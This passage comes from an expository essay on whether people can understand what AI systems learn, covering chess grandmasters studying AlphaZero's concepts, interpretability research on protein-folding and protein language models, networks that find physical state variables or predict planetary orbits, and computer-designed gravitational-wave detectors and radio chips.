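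Even a real improvement could have causes other than learning the concepts. The study had no control group, and by the third phase each grandmaster had seen a dozen or more puzzles in which the natural move was wrong, so they may have just learned to avoid natural moves. The researchers raise this possibility, but they expect it to affect world champions less than weaker players because world champions look for unusual ideas all the time. The possibility still matters because lessons on one concept also improved the student networks' play in random positions. The researchers compared those networks with others taught from random positions, but they made no such comparison for people. They could have shown some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts and then given everyone the same final puzzles. If only the players who had studied the right concept improved, a general habit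 of avoiding natural moves could not explain it.

As in the study of Go players, an answer counted as good if it matched the program's own choice. AlphaZero's moves are usually good, but a different move may be just as good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and looked at a famous opening in which Black has two replies that experts consider about equal. Before any search, two of the trained networks gave one reply a probability of 93% and 89%, and the other two gave the rival reply 89% and 86%, so the same answer could match one version and not another. The problem may be smaller for the puzzles, because they came from positions where the choice seemed to matter and also depended partly on search. Still, part of what the grandmasters learned could have been specific to one particular program. AlphaZero also plays for the best result against perfect replies, whereas people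 play opponents who get tired and run short of time, which may be what the grandmaster meant by "practically".

How the concepts were selected also limits the conclusion. Each one had to lie along a straight direction in AlphaZero's activations, explain a plan by itself and help another network play better. A concept that depended on a more complicated pattern would never have reached a grandmaster. So the study supports the claim that people can learn some machine concepts from examples, but not that they can learn all of them. It also gives no reason to think people couldn't learn the rejected concepts, because the rule for choosing a student network removed almost all of them.

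Passing the student test does not guarantee that people can learn a concept either. The student network adjusts many thousands of weights over fifty passes through the examples, while a grandmaster looks at four positions and looks for what they share. The five concepts that showed no improvement could in principle include one that networks can learn and people cannot, but four puzzles are too few to tell.

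### Larger studies and better lessons

The researchers call their human study preliminary and want a larger one. They had a fixed amount of time with the grandmasters and suspect that unlimited time might have produced deeper insights. They also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero, so they can see from its replies why a natural move fails instead of having to guess. Other groups will find it hard to repeat the experiment exactly. The puzzles are public, but AlphaZero's code and games belong to DeepMind, and the grandmasters' individual answers are private.

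In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) take the idea of interactive lessons further. They imagine a version of AlphaZero built on a language model that talks with a chess player, works out what she already understands and sets puzzles just beyond it. A player who is comfortable with sacrifices but weak at slow manoeuvring would get different puzzles from one with the opposite strengths. The system might also invent a name for a new concept so that they could discuss it.

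This is a proposal, and Kim and colleagues report no experiment with such a tutor. It would give grandmasters the explanations they lacked, but it would make a controlled study harder to run. Each player would get a different lesson because the tutor would respond to what the player said, so researchers would struggle to separate the effect of the concept from that of the conversation.

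## Protein models: accurate predictions from features without names

The grandmasters worked out some of AlphaZero's plans without help, but people can do nothing comparable with proteins. A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does in the body. The order of the amino acids is easy to read from a gene, but nobody can tell the shape by looking at the order. Kohli (2026), who oversees scientific research at Google DeepMind, says in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* that measuring one shape in a laboratory can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The company's network AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order, often about as accurately as experiments measure it, but researchers still disagree about what it learned.

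### Why energy models reached a limit

A protein chain normally settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, which is roughly the shape that best satisfies the attractions and repulsions between its parts. For a sequence *s*, the folded shape is therefore

*x*\* = the shape *x* that minimises *E*(*x*, *s*)

where *E* is the energy. Conventional programs such as Rosetta use a formula for *E* that people designed from known forces between molecules, and then search for the shape that minimises it. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, point out two difficulties. A formula simple enough to calculate quickly is hard to make accurate, and even a perfect formula would leave the program with far too many shapes to search.

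If each of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Buckner cites a much larger estimate by the biologist Cyrus Levinthal, 10¹⁴³ shapes. Even for the smaller number, a computer that checked ten trillion shapes a second would need about 10²⁷ years. Real proteins fold quickly, so they cannot go through every shape, and the problem of explaining how they avoid it became known as Levinthal's paradox.

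Buckner describes the principles behind the energy models as elegant once understood, but the models' accuracy seemed to have a firm limit. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, add that whether part of a chain is stable depends on its surroundings, and that simulating the physics was too slow even for moderately sized proteins.

### What AlphaFold takes in and puts out

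AlphaFold avoids much of the search by using evolutionary data. Its main inputs are the protein's own sequence and a multiple sequence alignment, which lines up related sequences from other organisms. If two positions keep changing together across many species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because changing only one would weaken the fold. For example, the human version of a protein might have a positive charge at position 12 and a negative one at position 60, while the fish version has the charges swapped.

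The network stores a list of numbers for every pair of amino acids and revises these lists in 48 successive blocks. Part of each block works on three amino acids at a time, because the three distances between them have to be consistent. If A is 5 units from B and B is 6 from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 apart. A final module turns the result into positions for every atom heavier than hydrogen. It also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100.

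The physics people know plays a small part in these predictions. The final module treats the amino acids as free-floating pieces and often breaks the chain between them, which no real protein does as it folds. A conventional energy formula then corrects impossible bonds, but Jumper and colleagues found that this step did not make the structures more accurate.

Researchers test such programs in CASP, a contest held every two years on proteins whose measured shapes nobody has yet published. In 2018 the first AlphaFold improved on earlier accuracy by 15%, according to Buckner, though Kohli says it was not accurate enough to be useful to scientists. In 2020 a redesigned version had a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein's backbone, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

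AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and other molecules. Kohli reports that DeepMind's database now holds more than 200 million predicted structures and that over three million scientists have used it. Researchers are still working out how proteins change shape and what they do.

Proteins without relatives are also still difficult. The researchers behind *In silico evolution of globular protein folds from random sequences* (2025) used a computer to evolve 200 artificial proteins. AlphaFold 3 gave confident structures for 83 of them. For one with a fold unlike any in nature, its average confidence was only 41.6, but this rose to 95.9 when the researchers supplied related sequences from their simulation. (These are the program's own scores, not comparisons with a measured shape.)

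### Fingerprints spread along the chain

Buckner conjectured in 2020 that networks predict folds so well because they detect complex "interaction fingerprints" spread over the whole chain. He compared these to the faint patterns that image classifiers use, since both would be useful for prediction, span the entire input and be beyond human understanding. At the time, results had been published only for the first AlphaFold.

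He took the term from Gainza and colleagues (2019), but their work gives the conjecture little support. They looked for fingerprints on the surfaces of already folded proteins to predict what would bind there. A network could still predict a fold from patterns spread along the chain, but people might be able to understand those patterns, as they can understand the average of 10,000 dots.

### A learned energy function

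*Match and Correct* (Khire, Manikandan and colleagues, 2026) describes two views of how such networks arrive at a structure. In the first view, the network recognises which known kind of fold the evolutionary data point to and then makes small adjustments. In the second, it has learned something like the energy function *E*. A network could do both.

Roney and Ovchinnikov tested the second view by giving AlphaFold a sequence with no related sequences, along with a candidate shape called a decoy. AlphaFold can use such a shape as a starting point. They then calculated

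score = (confidence per amino acid) × (confidence in the whole shape) × (similarity of AlphaFold's output to the decoy)

If AlphaFold can judge how well a sequence fits a shape, good decoys should score higher than bad ones. To test this, the researchers took 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each and compared the decoys' ranking by score with their ranking by true quality. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.925, compared with 0.760 for Rosetta's hand-made energy formula and 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network built for this purpose. The score also beat every method entered in the 2020 CASP contest for judging candidate structures.

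Without a decoy or related sequences, AlphaFold predicted the same proteins' shapes badly. Roney and Ovchinnikov conclude that it has learned to recognise a good shape but needs evolutionary data to find one.

"Energy" here means any function that gives its best scores near the true shape, not the physical quantity. The experiment shows what the function does, which chemists already had a concept for, but not what it consists of. The function could rank decoys well either by approximating real forces or by measuring how closely a shape resembles the thousands of natural proteins in the training data.

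### Charge and distance inside the network

In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) changed the representations inside three such networks, ESMFold, Boltz-1 and OpenFold (an open copy of AlphaFold 2), to test what the networks use in their computations. They studied two small shapes, the helix, in which the chain coils, and the hairpin, in which it doubles back on itself.

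In real hairpins, opposite charges on the two strands often help to hold them together. The researchers found a direction for charge in each network's representations. They took proteins with two helices joined by a loop and, in the early blocks, pushed the representation of one helix towards "positive" and the other towards "negative". All three networks then sometimes predicted a hairpin instead. Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge drove them about 10 ångströms apart, as a chemist would expect. In the later blocks, the researchers found a direction for distance, and using it to move the strands closer also produced hairpins.

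Lu and colleagues say that a structural biologist would recognise these mechanisms. The three networks also had much in common, even though ESMFold takes a single sequence as input and OpenFold and Boltz-1 take alignments. After a simple linear conversion, representations from OpenFold or Boltz-1 could replace ESMFold's own and still induce hairpins, though less often. Agreement between different methods is one of Buckner's tests for an artefact, and these features do fairly well on it.

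The results cover a limited part of folding. The shapes were 12 to 25 amino acids long, whereas Buckner's fingerprints would extend over the whole chain. Even replacing both kinds of representation in every block produced the intended shape only about 40% of the time. Like the probes used on AlphaZero, the method could find only features that already had names.

Khire and colleagues found a sign that OpenFold's middle layers also do important work that hardly shows up as distances between amino acids. They trained probes to read the final distances from each layer. The simplest probe accounted for 50% of the variation in distance at the first layer and 83% by layer 18. It improved by only one percentage point between layers 18 and 33, then reached 93% at the end. But when the researchers switched off a component that processes the related sequences, working backwards from the last layer,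 predictions became much worse once this reached the middle layers. Khire and colleagues suggest that these layers bring in more evolutionary information, but nobody has described exactly what they compute.

### Thousands of features and a shortage of labels

A different method can find features without anyone naming them first. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) applied it to the smallest version of ESM-2, a protein language model that learns by filling in hidden amino acids in millions of natural sequences. This version has 320 units per layer, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things because features can overlap.

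A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to unpack them. It rebuilds each representation *x* from a long list of directions *d*:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *f* is the strength of one feature, and *b* is a constant. Training reduces the error in rebuilding *x* and also penalises the sum of the *f*'s, so only a few features are active at once. Suppose a layer has two units and the autoencoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It could rebuild the point (0.71, 0.71) from the first two directions at strength 0.71 each, for a total of 1.42, or from the third alone at strength 1. The penalty favours the second option, so two units can represent three features.

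Simon and Zou extracted 10,240 features from each layer and compared them with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts label parts of proteins. For each feature and concept they calculated

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the amino acids activating the feature that carry the label. Recall is the share of labelled regions in which the feature is active at least once. A feature matched a concept if F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was above 0.5. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched, about a quarter of the layer's features, and these covered up to 143 concepts. At most 46 single units matched in any layer. When the researchers shuffled ESM-2's weights, no features matched the biological concepts, so the matches depend on what the model learned.

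Across all layers, fewer than 20% of the features match a Swiss-Prot label. An unmatched feature may still correspond to a concept that biologists have but the database lacks. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that a standard catalogue of short functional patterns listed only about 350 in 2025. But the test for a match is loose. A feature with an F1 of 0.6 might be active in many places where the label does not apply, so even a labelled feature may differ from the human concept.

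Simon and Zou asked the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe 1,200 features, using examples of proteins that activated each one to different degrees. They then used the descriptions to predict how strongly other proteins would activate each feature. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72. Descriptions of features that matched Swiss-Prot well were hardly more accurate than descriptions of other features, so a missing label is weak evidence that a feature can't be described in words. One feature without a label detected a structure biologists already knew, the hexapeptide beta helix, which is a coil with a repeating pattern of six amino acids.

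In other cases, the feature was familiar but the database was missing an entry. One feature marks a spot in the Nudix box, a known pattern that helps to bind metal. It was strongly active in one protein that had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and another database, InterPro, confirmed that the protein has the pattern. A review on PREreview raises the question of why the label was missing, which matters because an ordinary search might have found the pattern too. Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) later checked features against more than 20 sources in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*. They found at least 491 missing labels for types of fold, and 615 features that picked out consistently similar shapes in proteins nobody had labelled.

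These studies are limited evidence against Buckner's conjecture. ESM-2 does not predict structures, and Simon and Zou describe extending the method to AlphaFold as a next step. The autoencoder also processes one amino acid's representation at a time and is trained to use few features for each. A fingerprint spread over the whole chain could therefore appear as hundreds of weak features in different places, or be lost in the part of the representation that the autoencoder does not reconstruct.

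### From an unnamed feature to the laboratory

Some researchers treat unexplained features as leads. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that features which help prediction but have no known function may point to unknown biological mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga, 2025) examines features linked to heat resistance in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some of these features marked amino acids and chemical bonds already known to stabilise nanobodies, while others marked amino acids that nobody had connected with stability and whose role is still unconfirmed. Experts had to work out by hand what each feature meant.

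Lu and colleagues cite a January 2026 post in which the company Goodfire reports using interpretability to identify a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. They also cite Wong and colleagues (2024), who discovered a class of antibiotics using explanations of a network's predictions. Those explanations were fragments of molecules, which a chemist can draw and look for in other compounds. The researchers had put what the network used into human terms before they made the laboratory finding, so the antibiotic case doesn't show that an unnamed feature is enough to lead to such a finding.

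### Relying on an opaque model

Doctors have long relied on things they do not fully understand. In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter (2026) gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that people have taken for over 70 years without a complete account of how it works. Carter also argues that nobody can use a discovery without being able to interpret it. This is less of a problem for AlphaFold than his warning suggests, because any structural biologist can read the atomic positions it outputs, even though the way the network reached them is obscure.

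Suppose a biologist uses AlphaFold to predict an enzyme's structure, then measures the enzyme with X-rays and finds that the prediction was right to within an ångström. Ideas from three philosophers help explain what she is entitled to believe, and why.

Paul Humphreys wrote in 2009 that a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know every element of it that bears on whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. The X-ray experiment doesn't make AlphaFold any less opaque to the biologist. No person could follow every multiplication in its 48 blocks, so if all of them are relevant, AlphaFold is essentially opaque to people. It would then be unsurveyable, but its concepts could still be translatable. If the relevant elements are instead things like charge and distance, AlphaFold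 is already less opaque than it was.

Eamon Duede, in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), separates using an opaque model to find a hypothesis from using it to justify one. The biologist used AlphaFold to find a hypothesis about her enzyme's shape, and the X-rays justified it. The network's opacity then matters no more than the identity of an anonymous caller whose tip the police have checked. (The check needs to be independent, though. Crystallographers often use a predicted structure to help interpret their X-ray data, which can bias the result towards the prediction.)

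Most of the 200 million predictions will never get such a check. A chemist who designs a drug to fit an unmeasured structure has to justify trusting AlphaFold's prediction by the program's record. Jumper and colleagues compared AlphaFold's confidence scores with the actual accuracy of its predictions for 10,795 protein chains and found a correlation of 0.76. This supports trusting a high score for a protein similar to those tested, but gives much less support for trusting one for a kind of protein that was not tested.

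Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it represents, keeps scientists from understanding the world through the model, and that opacity itself does not. On this view, the X-ray result matters beyond the one enzyme because it adds to the evidence that AlphaFold's outputs correspond to real structures. The link is strong for natural proteins with many known relatives but weak for an artificial fold like the one that scored 41.6.

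A link between predicted and real shapes does not explain why the enzyme folds as it does. For that, the biologist would need evidence that what the network uses also matters in the protein. Lu and colleagues changed charges inside a network, and a laboratory could make the corresponding change in a real chain. Buckner proposes a similar test for his fingerprints. If researchers used a fingerprint to work out how much of a chaperone, a molecule that helps others fold, they needed to produce a particular shape, and it worked, that would be strong evidence that the fingerprint was not an artefact. He adds that a good explanation depends on precision, accuracy and fit with the rest of science, as well as on being easy to understand. He therefore thinks a fingerprint could help to explain a fold even if nobody understood the fingerprint.

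## Physics: working variables and predictions without known laws

Nobody knows in advance what a protein network should have learned, but physicists already know the laws governing pendulums and planets, so they can compare what a network learns about these systems with accepted theory. Physicists and engineers have also used computers to design instruments that obey familiar physics but whose layouts surprised them.

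### Counting the variables in a video

Physicists describe a moving system by its state variables, a set of numbers that determine what it will do next. For a pendulum, these are usually the angle of the arm and how fast that angle is changing (its angular velocity). A double pendulum, which has a second arm hanging from the end of the first, needs four. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021), Chen, Huang and colleagues tried to find such variables from video alone, without giving the program any physics.

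Each frame had 128 by 128 pixels with three colour values each, or 49,152 numbers. A single frame does not show how fast anything is moving, so the researchers used two consecutive frames at a time. They trained a network to compress each pair into a shorter list of numbers and to predict the next pair from that list. If the predictions are good, the list must contain whatever determines the motion.

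The list was still too long, with 64 numbers in one version where four would do. To find out how many numbers the motion really needs, the researchers treated the lists as points in space. If the points lie along a line, doubling the distance from one of them takes in about twice as many neighbours. On a flat sheet it takes in four times as many, and in *d* dimensions 2ᵈ times as many, so

*d* = log₂( neighbours within 2*r* / neighbours within *r* )

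If the number of neighbours goes from 10 to 160, the ratio is 16 and *d* is 4. Chen and colleagues used a more careful version of this calculation, based on the distances from each point to its nearest neighbours. A second network then compressed the long list to *d* numbers, which are the new variables, and rebuilt the list from them.

A Columbia Engineering press release (2022), "Roboticists Discover Alternative Physics", reported an estimate of 4.7 variables for the double pendulum, which actually has four. Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs, which gave 4. That rule comes from mechanics, and ordinary rounding would have given 5. Zhang and Lipson (2024), in *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition*, got 3.52 when they reran the method and 4.02 with their own revised method.

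The counts differ more for systems with no accepted answer. The press release reports 24 variables for a fire and 8 for an air dancer, the inflatable waving figure seen outside car dealerships. Zhang and Lipson's rerun gave 10.4 for the fire and 4.3 for the air dancer, and their own method gave 8.0 and 3.6. The original program returned the same number each time the researchers restarted it, but the number evidently depends on the method as well as the system.

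### Familiar information in unfamiliar variables

According to the press release, two of the four variables for the double pendulum loosely matched the angles of the arms. The other two matched nothing the researchers tried, including velocities, energies and combinations of known quantities.

However, Chen and colleagues also tested the four variables together. They trained a small network to calculate the familiar quantities from all four, using the correct values for 30% of the data. Its typical error was about 10 degrees for each angle, and 88 and 127 degrees per second for the two angular velocities. The velocity errors are large, but the lowest errors from a simpler, linear way of compressing the data were 164 and 322 degrees per second. The four variables therefore contained much of the information about the familiar quantities, even though no single variable corresponded to a velocity.

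A single pendulum shows how this can happen. For small swings, and in suitable units, the angle θ and angular velocity ω obey

θ′ = ω and ω′ = −θ

where the dash means "rate of change of". Now let *u* = θ + ω and *v* = θ − ω. A little algebra gives

*u*′ = −*v* and *v*′ = *u*

These equations are just as simple and make the same predictions. Anyone who has *u* and *v* can recover the angle as (*u* + *v*)/2. But over a full swing, *u* has a correlation of about 0.71 with both the angle and the velocity, so a physicist who compared it with one familiar quantity at a time might conclude that it loosely resembles both but is neither.

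The program found different variables each time it restarted, and Columbia Engineering concluded that there are "alternative ways to describe the universe". That is true in the sense that *u* and *v* are an alternative to θ and ω, but a rival theory would have to make a different prediction about something, such as how the pendulum moves or what would happen if someone lengthened its arm. Boris Kramer, in *Learning state variables for physical systems*, a commentary published with the study, points out that the new variables have no units and that an expert still has to give them a meaning.

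The network's variables were harder to decode than a simple sum of two quantities. Zhang and Lipson found that these variables often jumped from one frame to the next, although the pendulum moved smoothly. If a council renumbered the houses in a street at random, a postman with a list could still find every house, but nobody could tell from the numbers which houses were neighbours. The original training did not penalise this kind of scrambling.

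Zhang and Lipson therefore trained a network with a penalty for sudden changes in its variables. They then used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. One of the variables for the single pendulum came out as approximately

(0.27 − 0.15 sin(θ + 1.48)) · sin(2θ − 0.9) − 0.74 sin θ − 0.26

No physicist would choose this variable, but anyone can calculate it from the angle. For the double pendulum, such formulas had an average squared error of 0.007, compared with 0.26 for the best formulas found for the older variables. The search for formulas had to start from the angles, so it can't yet translate the variables for a fire, where nobody knows what to use in place of the angles.

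If the unfamiliar variables describe the same physics, they should also give the same answers to questions that do not depend on the choice of variables. One such question is how often a pendulum swings back and forth when nudged from rest, since *u* and *v* repeat after the same time as θ and ω. In *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, Huang, Cho and Chen (2024) trained one network to find smooth variables and another to predict how they change. They used these to calculate where each system would come to rest and turned the answer back into a picture, which showed the pendulum hanging straight down. Their estimate of its natural frequency was about 5% too low. For the double pendulum, which has two natural frequencies, the estimates were 7% and 15% too high. These errors are considerable, but they look like imprecise measurements of ordinary physics and show no sign of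 a different physics.

### Accurate orbits and five laws of gravity

The pendulum networks used strange variables for a system that physicists could still recognise. In a model that predicts planetary orbits, researchers looked for the accepted law and did not find it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. Each example listed the positions of the sun and planets either every week or every six months, and the model learned to predict the next position.

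It did this very well. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, and it could continue an orbit accurately for a long time. In the simulation, the planets moved according to Newton's law of gravity,

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had learned anything equivalent to this law.

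They reasoned that how a model generalises from a few examples of a new task should reveal what it has learned. They made 100 small training sets in which the right answer depended only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine what happens next in Newton's theory, and trained copies of the model further on these sets. If the model already organised orbits by those quantities, it should have given similar answers for orbits with similar values. But its answers were often similar for very different orbits, and often differed for orbits that were nearly identical.

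The researchers also trained the model to predict the force on a planet. When they gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression to find the formula that best described its predictions. They repeated the search on five separate samples of solar systems.

| Sample | Formula for the predicted force, apart from a constant |
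|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / *m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

The formulas have almost nothing in common. Three of them leave out distance and always give a value between 0.54 and 1, so their strongest force is less than twice their weakest. In Newton's law, halving the distance quadruples the force. The search method seems sound, because it recovered Newton's law from every sample when the researchers applied it to a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

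### A foreign framework, shortcuts or ellipses

Vafa and colleagues conclude from these results that the model behaves as if it had collected shortcuts that work for particular tasks and fail elsewhere, much as KataGo's way of judging groups of stones fails on rings. They favor this over another possible reading, that the model understands planets through a framework of its own that doesn't use force.

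The strange formulas do not support the idea that the model learned a foreign conceptual framework. They describe its predictions of force, which were wrong, rather than its predictions of orbits, which were right. They also change from sample to sample, and may only be a search program's best fit to errors that follow no rule.

Vafa and colleagues found clearer signs of a shortcut in models trained on the board game Othello. They trained these models further to reconstruct the whole board from a list of moves. When a reconstructed board was wrong, it often still had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The models had apparently learned to group boards by which moves could come next, because their original training only required them to predict moves. People can understand this grouping, even though players don't think of a board that way.

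A model that has not learned Newton's theory may still have learned more than a collection of shortcuts. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a force, and his description predicts orbits well. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer might do something similar in *From Kepler to Newton*.

They first examined a fault in how the orbit model of Vafa and colleagues receives positions. Each coordinate falls into one of 7,000 bins, and each bin starts with its own random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than distant ones. In the trained model, the best straight direction for a coordinate accounted for only 86% of its variation, and a circular orbit became a blurred cloud of points. Applying Newton's law requires an accurate distance, which is hard to calculate from such a blurred map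 of positions.

Liu and colleagues then trained their own models on simpler orbits, with one planet around a fixed sun, and entered the positions as ordinary numbers. They also varied how many past positions a model could see. This matters because two positions a short time Δ*t* apart are enough for a Newtonian prediction. In one dimension, and writing *a* for the acceleration that the force produces,

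next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + *a* · Δ*t*²

Suppose a planet goes around a circle of radius 1, in units where its acceleration towards the sun is also 1, and Δ*t* is 0.2. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). Without the last term, the formula would send it straight to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate and puts the planet at (0.980, 0.199), back on the circle. A model that is given only two positions therefore has to compute something like the force, while one that is given 100 can fit an ellipse through them and follow the curve.

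The researchers looked for both kinds of quantity with linear probes, the weighted sums that other groups had applied to AlphaZero. Each number is the share of a quantity's variation that the best probe accounted for.

| Positions the model could see | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The model with the longer context also made better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors. So a transformer can predict orbits well and represent forces poorly while using a framework that people developed before Newton's.

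This reduces the need for a foreign framework as an explanation, but it doesn't settle what the original orbit model learned. Liu and colleagues trained different models on easier data, and the original model's poor map of space would also make it harder to fit an accurate ellipse. As with AlphaZero, finding something with a probe does not show that the model uses it. Vafa and colleagues had already warned that researchers may be able to read several different descriptions from the same network.

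Changing the original model's representations would be more informative. Researchers would first have to find the features it uses without specifying them in advance, perhaps with sparse autoencoders like those used on protein models. They could then alter one feature partway through an orbit. If the features form a framework, the model should predict a different but coherent path for the planet, and the same alteration should have the same kind of effect in other solar systems and whether positions are a week or six months apart. If the model relies on shortcuts, a feature that matters for small, round orbits might have no effect on long, thin ones.

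Researchers could also test the model on a new situation, such as a simulated sun that suddenly loses half its mass, after giving it a few examples of the resulting orbits. A model with a general account of motion should adapt quickly to many kinds of orbit, whereas one that relies on shortcuts might improve only on orbits close to the examples. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based model would handle unfamiliar situations better than one that fits ellipses.

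Consistent results in such tests would show that the model has a framework, but it could still be a human one. To show that the framework is non-human, researchers would have to rule out ellipses, forces and the many less recognizable forms of both, such as the sine formula for the pendulum. Nobody has reported such results for the orbit model, and shortcuts are the simpler explanation of its behaviour so far.

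### Detectors with layouts that nobody drew

Computers have also produced designs that work, at least in simulation, but puzzled the people who asked for them. Some are for gravitational-wave detectors, which measure the tiny stretching of space caused by events such as black hole collisions. In the American detector LIGO, a beam splitter sends laser light down two arms, each four kilometres long, and a passing wave slightly changes how the returning beams combine.

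A designer with only ten mirrors and beam splitters has more than 100 million possible layouts. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) made it possible to choose between layouts by adjusting numbers. They simulated a grid of beam splitters, each surrounded by four mirrors, with lasers entering from the sides. They could adjust the strength of each laser, the distances and the share of light that each mirror let through. Making a mirror perfectly transparent in effect removes it, so different settings of one grid produce different layouts.

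A program called Urania started from thousands of mostly random settings, adjusted them step by step to make the simulated detector more sensitive, and removed parts that made no difference. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, it had found 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO detectors. To make the comparison fair, Krenn and colleagues also tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each range of frequencies. The table gives the largest gain in sensitivity for each target.

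| Target | Gain over tuned Voyager | Gain over original Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| General use | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| Supernovae | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

The gains are measured against a version of Voyager that was already tuned, so they must come from the new layouts. For neutron-star mergers the average gain is 4.1 times, which Krenn and colleagues estimate would let a detector observe 68.7 times as many events. A detector that can see four times as far covers about 64 times the volume of space. These results come from simulations.

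Krenn and colleagues then worked out how several of the best designs operate. Most of these share an unusual layout. They send light from two lasers into the far ends of the arms, rather than splitting one beam between the arms, and have the beam splitter at the corner where the arms meet. If the lasers are exactly out of step and a mirror closes one of the two outputs, the laser light cancels at the other output while the signal from the gravitational wave adds up. The layout responds to gravitational waves just as LIGO's does, but one design uses two 36-watt lasers where Voyager uses a single 152-watt laser. The researchers have put all 50 designs in a public collection so that others can look for further techniques.

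### An opaque design without an opaque concept

When engineers cannot explain a design that works, the computer that found it may not have an explanation either. Urania didn't need one, because it stored the settings of simulated detectors and changed them in whatever direction raised the score. A camper can quiet a flapping tent in much the same way, tightening one rope and loosening another until the noise stops. The final arrangement of ropes may be hard to explain, and the camper never had an explanation for it.

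The way a search progresses can also make it look more thoughtful than it was. Krenn and colleagues report that sensitivity often stayed level for a long time and then jumped, and they describe these jumps as the discovery of new strategies. But a search can produce such jumps without representing a strategy. If two mirrors help only when both have the right settings, sensitivity will hardly change until both are nearly right, and then it will rise quickly.

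The difference affects where researchers should look for an explanation. If a network holds a concept, they can look for it in the network's representations, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero. Urania has no such representations, so the physicists studied the detector itself. They could follow the light through it and identify what each part did, using the physics they had supplied to the simulator. A design with hundreds of interacting parts might be unsurveyable, or too complicated for anyone to take in, but that would not mean it involved an alien concept.

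Computer-designed radio chips are a less clear case, because neural networks help to produce them. Engineers usually design the metal parts that guide radio signals by adjusting standard shapes, which can take years of expertise. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*, Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024) allowed arbitrary shapes. They used networks to predict how these shapes would behave and to help find ones that behaved as an engineer had asked. They emphasise that the method produces a design in minutes and gives access to designs that were previously out of reach. The trade article *Does This Count as Alien Technology?* describes some of the results as very unexpected.

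The strange shape of such a chip, like the layout of a detector, is not good evidence of a machine concept, because a long search using features that any engineer would recognise could have produced it. But a network that predicts how shapes behave may well have learned features of its own, such as gaps in the metal that block certain frequencies, and engineers may not have noticed some of them. Researchers would have to study the network to find out.

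Engineers can test a finished chip without answering that question, just as researchers can use X-rays to check a predicted protein. ZME Science warns that faults in such chips may be harder to trace and repair than faults in conventional ones. That difficulty comes from the chip's design, so it would remain even if researchers could explain every feature in the network that helped to make it.

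## Mathematics: verified proofs that no one has understood

Engineers can test a chip that they cannot explain, but for most of history mathematicians could check a proof only by following its reasoning, so anyone who vouched for one had understood its steps. In 2026, AI systems proved famous conjectures. Computers have checked the proofs, but people are only beginning to understand them.

### The four-colour theorem and surveyable proofs

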